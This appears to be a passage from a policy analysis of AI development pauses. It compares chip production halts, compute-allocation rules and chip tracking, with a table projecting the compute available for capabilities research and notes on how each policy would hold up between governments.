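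A production halt fixes the size of the chip stock, while a rule on how companies use their chips changes the share devoted to capabilities research. The example company in Larsen and Dean's plan devotes 64 percent of its computing power to that research. Under the rule reserving 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, only 5 percent would remain. Lifland and colleagues assume that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5 percent of computing power to capabilities research. The table applies these shares to the world's stock and gives the results as percentages of the initial stock.

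| Policy | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 64 | 161 | 406 | 1,024 |
| Production halt only | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 70/25 rule only | 10 | 25 | 63 | 160 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A rule limiting capabilities research to 10 percent of computing power reduces that research's computing power at once. But the stock of chips keeps growing, and after two years 10 percent of it equals what developers use for capabilities now. A production halt alone never reduces the computing power available for capabilities research below the present level. Combining the rule with a halt keeps it at about a sixth of that level, as long as the rule covers every training-capable chip and inference-only chips don't free the old ones for research. Better methods would still let developers do more with that computing power.

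*If Anyone Builds It* similarly calls stopping production simple, but says that somebody would still have to monitor the old chips to make sure they ran only low-capability models. The hard pause is less strict, since its approved models might include today's best. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that limits on training matter less once dangerous models exist, because governments then have to control inference.

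Lifland and colleagues also propose a rule that would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This rule would work badly with a hard pause, because if nobody trained new frontier models, every existing model would reach the minimum age within nine months and companies could then use the best of them for research. Governments would instead need a fixed ceiling on model ability, which Lifland and colleagues mention as a more complicated option.

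A pause should probably start with the use of chips and extend to the factories later. A company could begin before any government acts. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a conditional pause in which one company stops frontier training, moves its researchers to safety and products, and resumes if others don't follow. But as Irving notes, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. If a government ordered companies to use all their computing power for inference and placed inspectors in them, the evidence about domestic rivals would be much clearer. Chip designers could prepare inference-only designs in the meantime.

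Combining a production halt with the treaty draft's chip tracking is harder to justify, since Koopmanschap and Barten expect good tracking to make a halt unnecessary. But a halt would limit how much computing power a government could seize, which matters because it might expel the inspectors. After two years of tracked production, a data center holding 1 percent of the world's stock would contain about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, compared with 400,000 if production had stopped at the start. A government that seized it could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 12 days instead of 72. Governments that trust each other to keep the inspectors in place could reasonably choose tracking, which costs much less, but the United States and China don't have that trust now.
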